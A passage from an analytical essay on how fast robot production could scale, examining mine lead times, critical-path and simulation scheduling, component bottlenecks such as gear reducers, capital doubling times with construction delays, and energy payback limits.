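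Denain and Rivière use factory construction times in the same way to correct a forecast. They suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027 and ask how many humanoids the world could be making per year by the end of 2030. They count only about two of those three years as production at full speed, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. Partly for this reason, the range they call plausible, 5 to 10 million a year, is lower than the 10 to 30 million they get from the growth rates of past booms.

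### How long mines take

The data company S&P Global publishes the most widely used figures for mines. Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan (2024), in *Mine development times*, break down the average for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023, in years:

| Metal | Discovery, exploration and studies | Decision to build | Construction to startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
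| Copper | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| All 127 mines | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

The right figure for a scenario depends on how far along the mine is when the scenario begins. On these averages, a company that has studied its deposit and secured permits and funding needs 2.3 years, or about 28 months. If it has finished its studies but not yet decided to build, it needs 3.8 years, or 46 months. If it still has to find the ore, it needs almost 16 years. The 36 months in the invented chain therefore apply to a deposit that has already been found and studied. The IEA also gives a total of about 16 years, but its four to five years for construction may include some of the waiting that S&P Global counts separately.

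The latest update, *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026), covers 232 mines. The 203 that have opened took 14 years on average, while the 29 that have not are on course to take nearly 30. Manalo compares this with lead times in the 1990s, which were about a fifth as long. That comparison exaggerates the change because the study includes only mines discovered since 1990. Any that opened before 2000 had therefore taken less than ten years, while the projects still waiting are the slow ones from every year since 1990.

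The choice of mines has just as large an effect within one country, and S&P Global has published both a short and a long average lead time for the United States. The three American mines among the 127 took 13 years on average, less than those in Canada or Australia. When Bonakdarpour and colleagues added ten American projects that had not opened, the average rose to almost 29 years, the second longest in the world.

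All these mines were also developed under ordinary laws and with ordinary access to money. Manalo (2024) attributes the growing gap between the end of studies and the start of construction to financing and permits. The Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines took 29 years, twelve of them between the end of its studies and its first production, as it changed owners and had trouble raising capital. In an economy badly short of metal, such a mine would probably find investors within months.

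High demand is less likely to speed up permitting. Manalo (2023) puts permitting at seven to ten years in the United States and about two in Australia and Canada. The deposit for the Resolution copper project in Arizona was discovered in 1995, on land that Native American tribes consider sacred. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, still thought the mine could open as early as 2030. By Manalo's update of July 2026, Resolution had won a court case and passed the biggest federal hurdle, but it still lacked state permits and its expected opening had moved to the mid-2030s. In Ecuador, the government revoked the environmental licence of the Loma Larga gold project four months after granting it, and the project now cannot proceed. A scenario can assume that governments will waive such rules, but the map should then list that political assumption as an event.

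### Why single estimates come out too early

A forward pass with one figure per step tends to give a date that is too early, even when every figure is a fair guess. The trouble comes where paths merge. Suppose an assembly plant needs ten inputs and each has a 90 percent chance of being on time. If the delays are independent of one another, the chance that all ten are on time is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

The plant starts late about two times out of three, although each of its ten suppliers looks reliable. For a 90 percent chance of starting on time, each supplier would have to deliver on time 99 percent of the time. Early deliveries do not make up for late ones, because the plant cannot start until the last part arrives.

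Steps can also run late by much more than they can finish early. A mine planned to take 36 months might open half a year early, but it could easily open two years late. Suppose the mine in the invented chain is equally likely to take 30, 36 or 60 months, and the refinery 18, 24 or 48. If the other steps take exactly as long as planned, there are nine equally likely cases. The table shows the month in which the first robots are produced in each case.

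| | Refinery 18 | Refinery 24 | Refinery 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine 30 | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| Mine 36 | 42 | 42 | 54 |
| Mine 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

The middle estimates still give month 42, but the average of the nine cases is month 51, and the robots arrive by month 42 in only four of them. Six of the nine extra months come from the lopsided range for the mine, which averages 42 months instead of 36. The other three come from the merge, because the refinery sometimes finishes after the mine.

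The Navy's PERT method dealt with part of this problem. For each step, its planners collected an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration and combined them into

expected duration = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6.

This allows for lopsided ranges. But PERT then added up the expected durations along the path that looked longest, so it left out the chance that another path would take longer.

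Simulation allows for both. A computer draws a duration for every step from its range, does the forward pass, records the finishing date and repeats this thousands of times. The nine cases above cover every combination of durations for two uncertain steps. Thirty steps with three durations each would give about 200 trillion cases, so the computer takes a random sample. The result is a spread of finishing dates and a count of how often each step was critical. The mine is critical in seven of the nine cases and the refinery in the other two, so a planner who watches only the mine would sometimes miss the step that sets the finishing date.

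A simulation's results depend on its ranges, and people who invent ranges tend to make them too narrow, so records are a better guide. The 127 mines took between 6 and 32 years, according to Manalo. The draws also have to reflect common causes of delay. If the same permit office or shortage of engineers slows both the mine and the refinery, they will tend to be late together. If their delays match perfectly, only the three cases on the table's diagonal remain, the average arrival falls to month 48, and the robots arrive by month 42 in two of the three cases. Treating such delays as independent overstates the delay the merge causes. If a step may never finish, as with Loma Larga, an average date no longer makes sense, and the useful result is the chance of having robots by a given month.

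### When several steps need the same crews

The forward pass, and any simulation built on it, starts each step as soon as its inputs are ready, whether or not workers and equipment are available. For example, the arrows show that parts need metal, but not that the mine and the refinery both need the only heavy crane in the region.

The invented chain starts work at four sites in month 0. Suppose each site needs one specialised crew, and a crew can work at only one site at a time. Three crews are enough to keep to the schedule, because one of them can build the parts factory and then the assembly plant by month 21. With two crews, one spends 36 months at the mine while the other spends 24 months on the refinery, 12 on the parts factory and 9 on the assembly plant. The second crew therefore needs 45 months, so the first robots come in month 46, and no other division of the work is faster. With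 a single crew, they come in month 82. The slack of 12, 27 and 32 months at the three sites other than the mine applies only if each site has its own crew.

A shortage of construction workers can also delay full production without delaying the first output. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, each with some 2,000 construction workers, or 40,000 in all. If only 10,000 suitable workers are available and each factory takes a year, they can build five at a time. The first five factories open on schedule, but the last five open after four years instead of one.

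When robots serve as the construction crews, a scenario may count the same robots more than once. For example, it may have its first million robots open mines, build factories and build data centres in the same year, with the full million working on each job. One can catch this by adding up the robots working on all steps in each month and comparing the total with the number in service. If the total is larger, some steps have to wait until others release their robots. Each wait adds a new arrow to the map, and the forward pass has to be redone.

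## Finding which input runs out first

The critical path gives the month when a chain's first robots appear. How many more can be built depends on the yearly supply of each input, so the check needs the number of robots made per year, but scenarios more often give the number in service.

### From robots in service to robots made

If a share d of the robots in service retires every year, then

change in stock per year = production − d × stock.

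When production grows at a steady rate g, the stock ends up growing at the same rate, so it changes by g × stock each year. Putting that on the left-hand side and rearranging gives

stock = production / (g + d).

A stock that starts above or below the level given by this formula soon moves towards it. With g at 0.69 and d at 0.2, about 90% of the relative gap closes in two and a half years.

Suppose a scenario has a billion robots in service, the number doubles every year, and none retire. When the stock passes a billion, production must be running at 0.69 × 1 billion, or about 690 million a year. Makers produced 500 million robots in the previous twelve months and must produce a billion in the next twelve, so a scenario's production figure depends on which period it covers.

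If a fifth of the robots retire each year, production has to be about 890 million a year. This rate fits robots that break down at random, after five years on average. If every robot instead lasts exactly five years, those retiring now were built when production was a thirty-second of today's, so about 715 million a year is enough. Most robots in a fast-growing fleet are new, so their lifetime affects the required production much less than it would in a fleet of constant size.

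### Why the slowest input ends up setting the pace

Leontief's input-output tables assume that an industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions, and the same assumption works for a robot's parts. If each robot needs a set number of each part, then

output = the smallest of (supply of each input / amount needed per robot).

If there are enough motors for 900,000 robots and enough gears for 500,000, the factories make 500,000 robots and have motors left over. Gears are the binding input, so a bigger motor factory would not increase the number of robots made.

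Scenarios often make several exponential claims side by side. Robot factories might quadruple their capacity every year, while motor production doubles and gear production grows by 41 percent. All three claims can be true, but robot output can follow the fastest only while the other inputs have capacity to spare. An input's spare capacity ratio is the output it could support divided by current output. The limit binds when the growing demand has caught up with the growing supply:

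current output × e^(fast rate × t) = supportable output × e^(slow rate × t)

t = ln(spare capacity ratio) / (fast rate − slow rate).

From then on, robot output grows at the slow rate. The crossing time depends on the logarithm of the spare capacity, so it is much less sensitive to the size of that capacity than to the growth rates.

### Gears for humanoid robots

In their robot study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, with production doubling every 6 months. It also made about 81,000 four-legged robots, doubling every 10 months, and 570,000 robotic arms, doubling every 8 years. The year's output also included 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones.

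The part closest to running out is the reducer, a precision gear unit between a motor and a joint. Motors spin fast but with little torque, and the reducer lowers the speed and raises the torque enough to lift a limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers for joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Each supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

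The spare capacity ratio is therefore 500,000 / 16,000, or about 31. A doubling time of six months is a growth rate of 1.39. If gear supply stays fixed, the limit binds after

ln(31) / 1.39 = 2.5 years.

Counting from the middle of 2025, that is the end of 2027. If gear supply doubles every two years, a growth rate of 0.35, the limit binds after

ln(31) / (1.39 − 0.35) = 3.3 years,

in the autumn of 2028, when the world is making about 1.6 million humanoids a year. Growth then drops from fourfold a year to 41 percent. Extending the humanoid trend to 2031, as Denain and Rivière do while warning that it is speculative, gives about 75 million robots a year. With gears as the limit, production in mid-2031 would be about 4 million.

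Denain and Rivière also calculated ceilings for other parts. The last column below shows how long the six-month doubling, starting from mid-2025, would take to reach each ceiling if the supply of that part never grew.

| Part | Humanoids a year that world supply allows | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 3.0 |
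| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 3.1 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | 3.1 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 3.3 |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2,500,000 | 3.6 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 3.9 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 4.1 |

The highest ceiling is nine times the lowest, but production would reach it only 19 months after reaching the lowest. If the supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers became unlimited, strain-wave reducers would stop the growth after another six months. Reaching the figure of 1.6 million robots in 2028 therefore requires more gears and, by then, a supply of torque sensors and encoders about a quarter larger.

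Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are much further from their limits. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes, so today's camera factories could supply more than a billion humanoids a year. Even if camera production never grew again, the humanoid trend would take eight years to reach that limit. Gears bind first, even with gear supply growing and camera production held flat. Once gears have slowed robot production to a two-year doubling, the camera limit arrives about 19 years after the gear limit instead of five. Each time one input binds, the crossing times of all the others have to be recalculated.

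### How much the starting figures matter

The latest counts agree fairly well with the trend. The market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). That is almost 50,000 a year, close to the 45,000 or so that the six-month doubling predicts for the middle of that period. An industry committee counted far more, over 40,000 from China alone (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*). If gear supply is fixed, the higher count brings the limit forward by only about four months. If production starts from IDC's count but doubles once a year, the limit is delayed from late 2027 to the summer of 2029.

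The six-month doubling may not last, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, as Denain and Rivière point out. By IDC's count, about 69 percent of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to places such as labs, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres.

The ceilings are also uncertain. Denain and Rivière divided world production of each part by the number used in one fairly simple humanoid, and assumed that robot makers would get the entire supply. Other customers would keep buying, so the real ceilings are lower. But manufacturers publish so little that the production estimates for sensors, screws and motors are probably too low. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, considers it nearly impossible to estimate demand for robot parts, because robots have no standard parts list and data on suppliers are poor.

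The figure for strain-wave reducers, the compact gears in wrists and other tight spaces, does look too high. Denain and Rivière put world production at about 12 million a year. Leaderdrive, the largest Chinese maker, sold 425,000 in 2025, according to 中财网's *人形机器人量产加速 绿的谐波龙头优势全面爆发* (2026). Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) puts the company's share of the world market at about 15 percent, which would make that market about 2.8 million. Demand from robotic arms, the main use, also suggests a lower figure. At three to six gears each, the 570,000 arms made in 2025 needed between 1.7 and 3.4 million.

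Factories could make more strain-wave gears than they sell, and the Japanese market leader, Harmonic Drive, alone has capacity for 3.47 million in 2026, according to 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026). But a world total of 3 or 4 million seems more likely than 12 million. At twelve per robot, that is enough for 250,000 to 350,000 humanoids instead of a million, so strain-wave gears would run out before the other two kinds. At six months per doubling, correcting this error brings the strain-wave limit forward by only nine to twelve months.

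The number of strain-wave gears per humanoid robot is uncertain too. *行業概覽*, the industry overview in a Chinese gear maker's draft share prospectus, puts it at about 20, but its shipment figures work out to about 10 in 2025 and 15 in 2030.

Ceilings for different products can't be added when the products use the same parts. In Denain and Rivière's figures, a four-legged robot needs four planetary reducers, so world supply allows 500,000 humanoids or 750,000 four-legged robots, but not both. If both trends continue and gear supply stays fixed, the planetary reducers run out after 1.9 years instead of 2.5. At that point, the world is making only about 230,000 humanoids a year. Checking each kind of robot separately would miss this earlier shortage.

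### What can raise a ceiling

A change that multiplies a ceiling by k postpones the limit by ln(k) / (fast rate − slow rate). If humanoids double every six months and gear supply doubles every two years, doubling the ceiling postpones the limit by eight months. The formula is useful for estimating how much time diversion, redesign or substitution would add, since each raises a ceiling once.

**Diversion from other uses.** The gain from diversion depends on how much of the input other customers take. *行業概覽*, a consultancy's overview, reports that humanoids took about 11 percent of the strain-wave gears that went into robots in China in 2025, and forecasts 82 percent by 2030. Diverting the rest to humanoids in 2025 would have multiplied their supply by nine, enough for about two more years of growth. In 2030, it would add little more than two months. Denain and Rivière's ceilings already assume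 complete diversion, so adding this gain to a scenario that starts from them would count it twice.

Humanoid robot makers could probably outbid most other customers for gears. Based on the sales figures in the prospectus, the two largest sellers in China received about 570 and 960 yuan per gear in 2025, or roughly $85 and $145. Twenty gears would make up 6 to 10 percent of the price of a $30,000 humanoid, so its maker would survive if gear prices doubled. But many of those gears would otherwise have gone into robotic arms, which the new factories may need.

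One also has to check that the diverted plant can make the part in question. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses weight to estimate how many robots car factories could make. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, and a robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so at half the efficiency the factories could make about a billion robots a year. An estimate based on floor space is much lower. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, against 0.1 cars for a car factory, so the same floor space would produce about 80 million robots a year. Neither estimate shows that the converted factories could make the gears robots need, though Todd acknowledges that a particular part, such as a sensor, could be the bottleneck.

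Some car suppliers are moving into robots. One firm that forges car parts, for example, now makes robot housings. Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* that an executive at the carmaker Chery estimates about 70 percent of automotive capabilities can transfer to robotics. The remaining 30 percent matters more for finding which input runs out first. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* finds that motors, power electronics and bearings overlap with electric cars, while force sensors for robots gain little from car production.

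**Inventories.** A stockpile delays the limit without raising it. Suppose gear supply is fixed and makers have six months' output in stock when demand catches up with supply. Because the shortfall starts small, the stock lasts about eight and a half months. By then, robot production is 2.7 times what the gear factories can support, and it falls by more than 60 percent when the stock runs out. The test is to find out who holds the stock, how many months it would last at the scenario's pace, and whether the parts fit, since gears made to one customer's design may be useless to another.

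Redesigning robots to use half as many gear reducers would double the number that can be built from the same supply. Denain and Rivière mention that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers, and they think warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full hands. Tesla, however, uses complex hands in its Optimus robot, which McKinsey counts as having 28 actuators in the body and 50 more in the latest hands. If the industry follows Tesla, Denain and Rivière think each robot could need at least three times as many reducers, which would bring the limit forward by about a year. Scenario writers who rely on simpler robots should therefore also state that those robots can do the jobs assigned to them, including repair work in a mine.

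Makers can also redesign the production process. In *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫* (张, 2026), the head of the bearing and car-parts maker Schaeffler in China describes stamping a reducer part that the industry usually machines. He adds that assembling a single joint still takes dozens of bolts. The savings from a redesign count once the new process passes its tests on a production line.

Substituting one part for another helps only as far as the substitute has spare capacity. McKinsey suggests cycloidal gears as an alternative to strain-wave gears because they are easier to make in large numbers. On Denain and Rivière's figures, though, cycloidal gears have the lower ceiling, so the switch would move demand to the scarcer part. Even if all three kinds of reducer were perfectly interchangeable, the world's 17 million would be enough for about 770,000 humanoids at 22 each. That is about 50% more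 than the present ceiling and would delay reaching the limit by about five months.

New plants raise the growth rate of supply, so they can gain much more time than a single jump. Even without a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, hence the two-year doubling time. They think a surge could multiply output by 10 to 30.

Several companies have announced expansions. 中财网's *隆盛科技机器人量产提速 谐波减速器26年达20万台* (2026) reports that Longsheng, a Chinese car-parts maker, plans capacity for 200,000 strain-wave gears in 2026 and 500,000 in 2027. Gasgoo's *SKF Partners with Leaderdrive to Establish Joint Venture* (2026) reports that the two companies expect their venture to start operating by the end of 2026. EYOU, a Shanghai company that sells complete joints, told Tao and Zhang that it expects to ship more than a million joints in 2026, up from 95,000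 in 2025.

Announcements are weak evidence, however. At the end of 2024, Leaderdrive raised money for a plant to make a million more strain-wave gears a year. It has since delayed the plant's completion from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028, according to 虎嗅网's *宇树加大采购谐波减速器，绿的谐波赴港上市并拓展产品线* (2026). A stricter test is to count only plants under construction and check whether their machines are on order.

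Manufacturers may also have to wait for those machines. Roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a push or a pull, need very precise grinding. In a reply to the Shanghai stock exchange, Leaderdrive (绿的谐波, 2026) explains that only a few German and Japanese firms make good enough grinders and that delivery usually takes 12 to 24 months. On its present trend, humanoid production would grow fourfold to sixteenfold during that wait.

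Leaderdrive instead buys grinders from a Chinese company, Jiangsu Juanji, for 1.5 to 2 million yuan each. A comparable German machine costs €600,000 to €1 million. According to Leaderdrive, the Chinese grinders produce usable screws 80 percent of the time and work faster than imported ones on the hardest part. Leaderdrive's controlling owners also control Juanji, and the exchange had asked them to justify the purchases, so these claims deserve some skepticism. If they are even roughly right, the queue for imported grinders is a much smaller obstacle than it appears.

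### When a scarce input is not the limit

The opposite error is to call an input binding because little of it exists today, when the industry may be small simply because it has had few customers. McKinsey ranks strain-wave gears among the parts most likely to cause bottlenecks, since few companies make them and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier. Yet Leaderdrive, which makes these gears, used only 68 percent of its capacity in 2025. McKinsey says demand for humanoid parts is still too low for suppliers to invest in dedicated production lines.

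When an input limits production, its makers usually run at full capacity, their order books lengthen and their prices rise. Leaderdrive's order book for gears and metal parts grew by 36 percent in 2025, but its sales grew faster. At the end of each of the past three years, its orders on hand were worth between 5.2 and 5.6 months of that year's sales. Its competitor Laifual more than doubled its shipments in the first half of 2026, while its cost per gear fell by 27 percent. According to the prospectus, leading suppliers deliver within three to four weeks, whereas a large transformer takes more than two years. Gears evidently did not hold back humanoid production in 2025.

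Leaderdrive's gear sales rose by 72.5 percent in 2025, mostly because the company used machines that had been idle. Its capacity use rose from about 43 to 68 percent, which by itself would raise output by nearly 60 percent, so capacity can have grown by only about 9 percent. Laifual's plant was already 95 percent full in early 2026. Neither company can keep growing this way without new machines. If all reducer supply did grow by 72.5 percent a year, reducers would not limit humanoid production until the summer of 2029, at nearly 5 million humanoids a year.

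An input can also be scarce for one company but not for the world. China processes about 90 percent of the rare-earth magnets used in strong motors, and Elon Musk has said that magnet supply affected production of Optimus. The supply problem comes from export licences, which belong on the map as an event. Chinese companies made 95 percent of the humanoids in IDC's count, so a shortage that affects only the other 5 percent would barely change the world total.

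Sometimes demand limits production more than any input does. IDC expects robot shipments to exceed 750,000 by 2030. Even with the lowest of Denain and Rivière's ceilings, a gear supply that doubles every two years would allow about 2.8 million in the middle of that year. On IDC's forecast, gear makers would have no reason to expand as fast as they could. In a scenario where robots can do most manual work, they would have a strong incentive to do so, and their current factory size would be a poor guide to what they could make three years later.

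## Doubling times when the chain builds its own capacity

The gear calculation took the growth rate of supply from an estimate of how fast gear makers would expand. When a chain builds its own machines, that rate depends on the chain's own output.

The simplest model has only one kind of capital, which stands for robots, factories and mines together. Each unit makes a new units a year, beyond those that replace worn-out ones, and all of them go back into the chain. If they start work at once, then

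change in stock per year = a × stock.

The stock grows at rate a, so it doubles in 0.693 / a years. If a dollar's worth of machinery makes 70 cents' worth of new machinery per year, then a is 0.7 and the stock doubles in almost exactly one year. The original machinery makes about 70 percent of the addition, and the machinery added during the year makes the rest.

A chain that sells part of its output grows more slowly. If half goes to customers, the growth rate falls from 0.7 to 0.35 and the doubling time rises to two years. Most of today's machinery makes things other than machinery, which is one reason the world's capital grows slowly.

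### Two estimates from today's prices

Using the model requires a value for *a*. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates *a* in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and abundant AI that can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

The first estimate compares a factory's output with the value of the factory. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value (sales minus purchased materials and services) using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new capital, factories would take about two years to produce capital worth as much as their own.

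Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they think this has only a small effect on the doubling time. Labour accounts for very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but they expect that running factories day and night would more than offset this. Better management by AI might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their adjusted estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

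The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot running around the clock works three times as many hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI control makes it twice as productive per hour, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in five months.

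They reject five months as the doubling time because robots that double that fast would need new factories within weeks. They raise the figure to one or two years to account for the cost of building factories and the extra cost of building them quickly. They then halve it, assuming that half of a robot's cost is human thinking that AI could do almost for free. The result is again about a year or less, though they give this method less weight.

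The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because similar assumptions about AI bring both estimates down to about a year. Without assuming smarter management or cheaper cognitive work, the first method gives about two years and the second gives one to two years. Forethought labels the note as rough, and its conclusions vary. The main text gives a doubling time "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years".

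The first method also counts output that only replaces worn-out machinery, because value added includes it. If 8 percent of the stock wears out each year, a falls from 0.48 to 0.40. The method leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, so a ratio for manufacturing fits the whole chain only if those yield as much value added per dollar of capital as factories do.

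### Why a robot's payback time is too short

The five-month figure has a larger problem, shared by any estimate based on one machine's payback time. A robot earns its $240,000 by working in an existing factory, but doubling the number of robots requires doubling the factories too.

Suppose a $100,000 robot works with $900,000 of machinery and buildings, and together they make $500,000 of new capital a year. If half of that counts as the robot's wages, the robot pays for itself in under five months. But to double, the chain has to reproduce the full $1 million of capital, which takes two years of output.

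The price of a robot does include something for the factory that made it, but only a small slice. If the maker spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, each year's robots carry a tenth of it. A chain that doubles every year has to recover the whole cost in one year, so the factory part of each robot's cost is ten times higher. With s as the factory's share of the price and D as the payback time in years, the condition is

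$240,000 × D = $100,000 × (1 − s + 10s / D).

D is 1.1 years if factories account for a fifth of the price, about 1.5 years if they account for half, and two years if they account for all of it. Davidson and Hadshar's correction to one or two years is therefore about right, but they don't give the factories' share of the price, and where D falls in that range depends on it.

Binder's figures in *The AI industrial explosion* show an even wider gap. A $30,000 robot that does $260,000 of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots were the only capital, they would double in a month. The whole automated economy takes about a year to double, because most of the capital it has to reproduce is buildings and machinery.

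### Adding a delay

So far we have assumed that new capital starts work as soon as it is made. Now suppose that it starts T years later, where T is the average wait for a piece of capital. For a factory, T is about half the construction time plus the time for test runs.

The capital that starts work today came from the smaller stock of T years ago:

change in stock now = a × stock T years ago.

If the stock grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of exp(−gT), which is another way of writing e^(−gT). So

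g = a × exp(−gT).

The unknown g is on both sides because faster growth makes the delay more costly. Multiplying both sides by T × exp(gT) gives

gT × exp(gT) = aT.

The solution is

g = W(aT) / T,

where W is the Lambert W function. W(x) is the number that gives x when one multiplies it by e raised to that same number. For example, W(0.7) is 0.45, because 0.45 × e^0.45 is about 0.7. Many mathematical programs include W, but trial and error also works. With a at 0.7 and a delay of one year, a guess of 0.5 for g gives 0.42 on the right-hand side, which is too low, and a guess of 0.45 gives 0.45.

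The table shows doubling times in years.

| Delay | a = 0.7 | a = 1.4 | a = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 6 months | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 years | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

Without a delay, capital that is ten times as productive doubles ten times as fast. With a three-year delay, the same improvement shortens the doubling time only from 2.4 years to 0.9, so capital doubles about 2.6 times as fast. A scenario in which robots become ten times as productive and everything therefore happens in a tenth of the time leaves out the delay.

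A small percentage cut in the delay T raises the growth rate g more than an equal percentage increase in productivity a when gT exceeds 1, which happens when the chain doubles in less than 0.69 of the delay. The formula implies that a 1 percent increase in a raises g by about 1 / (1 + gT) percent, while a 1 percent cut in T raises it by about gT / (1 + gT) percent. At a = 0.7 and a three-year delay, gT is 0.87, so doubling a and halving T have similar effects. At a = 7 and the same delay, halving T cuts the doubling time from 0.93 years to 0.59, while doubling a cuts it only to 0.76.

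Allowing for a delay makes Forethought's first estimate look more plausible. Two years is the time factories would take to make their own value, or 1/a. Without a delay, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. With a at 0.48, a delay of about 13 months raises it to two years. The simple division of capital by output therefore already allows for a typical factory's lead time, although Davidson and Hadshar don't present it that way.

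### The first doubling is slower

The delay formula assumes that new capital is already arriving at the steady rate. If a chain starts with an empty pipeline, no new capital arrives until the first delay has passed. With a at 0.7 and a three-year delay, the stock stays flat for the first three years and reaches twice its starting size 4.4 years after the start. The second doubling takes 2.5 years, and later ones settle near the formula's 2.4.

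Someone who applies the steady rate from day one would therefore predict the first doubling two years too early. The chain soon reaches that rate but never makes up the lost time.

A real economy begins with some capital under construction, but much of it is the wrong kind. Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion* that today's American economy makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and raw metal. This is a second reason the first doubling is slow.

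### Do slow mines rule out yearly doubling?

A dispute in the comments under Forethought's post depends on the difference between steady growth and the start. A critic argued that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar, and that new mines take far too long to open to allow doubling times as short as Forethought's.

Davidson replied that the doubling time can be shorter than three years even if a mine takes three years to build. Robots could double every year while the number of mines rises eightfold in each three-year cycle. The chain would have to devote a larger share of its robot labour to mines, but Davidson thought this was feasible because mines cost much less than the rest of manufacturing's capital.

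For steady growth, the reply is correct. If the number of open mines doubles every year, there must be eight in three years for each one open today. Since a mine takes three years to build, the other seven must already be under construction. In general,

pipeline / operating stock = e^(gT) − 1 = 2^(T / doubling time) − 1.

The next table gives the number of mines in the pipeline for each mine in operation. The four-year row roughly fits a deposit that a company has studied but not yet decided to mine, and the sixteen-year row fits an undiscovered deposit.

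| Time until the mine opens | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 years | 7 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 years | 15 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 16 years | 65,535 | 255 | 8 |

A pipeline of seven mines is less expensive than it sounds, because most of them have only just begun. If builders spend evenly over the three years, the value tied up in unfinished mines is

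(e^(gT) − 1) / (gT) − 1 = 2.4

times the value of the operating ones. Mining therefore needs 3.4 times as much capital as it would without the delay. If mines would otherwise be 5 percent of the chain's capital, the delay adds an extra 12 percent to the total. Davidson's claim that the chain could afford this is plausible. In Binder's many-sector model, even five times as much capital for copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.78.

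The reply depends on mines being a small, slow part of a mostly fast chain. If every link had a three-year delay, yearly doubling would require

a = 0.693 × 8 = 5.5,

so each dollar of capital would have to make $5.50 of new capital a year. Forethought's own ratio for manufacturing is about 0.5.

At the start, though, the critic has the better case. An industry that has been growing by 3 percent a year, with a three-year build time, has new capacity under construction equal to about 9 percent of its operating stock. Nothing else will open in the next three years, whatever anybody decides today. If everything that uses metal doubled every year from the first day, it would need eight times as much metal by the end of year three, but the mines would supply only about 9 percent more. The seven new mines needed for each existing one could be under construction by then, but none would have produced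 anything.

How much this delays a scenario depends on how much metal it needs early on. If robot production starts at a million a year and doubles every year, and each robot contains 20 kilograms of copper, it would take more than six and a half years for the robots to use a tenth of today's annual copper output. A company that starts a mine in year three would have it open in time. But the new factories, machines and power lines also need copper, and a scenario in which all of these double every year doesn't leave that time to open a mine.

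The reply also assumes that the deposits are ready. If a mine takes sixteen years from discovery to opening, doubling every year requires more than 65,000 projects for every working mine, which is absurd. Davidson asked how much of the delay was red tape, and how much faster the work could go day and night with ten times the money. Those questions are the right ones for the years before construction, because a fast chain would have to cut that time drastically, use deposits that companies have already studied, or enlarge existing mines.

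Davidson also answered the point about prices by saying that the estimate already includes resources, since value added can come from mining as well as manufacturing. That is true at today's prices and ore grades, but it leaves open what happens when every factory needs the same metal in the same year.

### Energy as a link that uses its own output

Mines delay the start of a chain, but energy can limit its steady growth rate. Making solar panels and power stations takes energy, so an energy industry that grows fast enough uses all the energy it produces.

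The relevant quantity is the energy payback time. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, define it as the time a renewable energy system takes to generate as much energy as went into producing it. Pearce (2008), in *Thermodynamic limitations to nuclear energy deployment as a greenhouse gas mitigation technology*, treated all the plants of an industry as one and derived the limit on its growth. Suppose a fleet produces 100 units of energy a year and grows by 20 percent, so the new plants will produce 20 units a year. If the payback time is five years, building them takes 5 × 20 = 100 units, and nothing is left for anyone else. In general,

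share of output left over = 1 − growth rate × energy payback time,

which reaches zero when the growth rate is one divided by the payback time.

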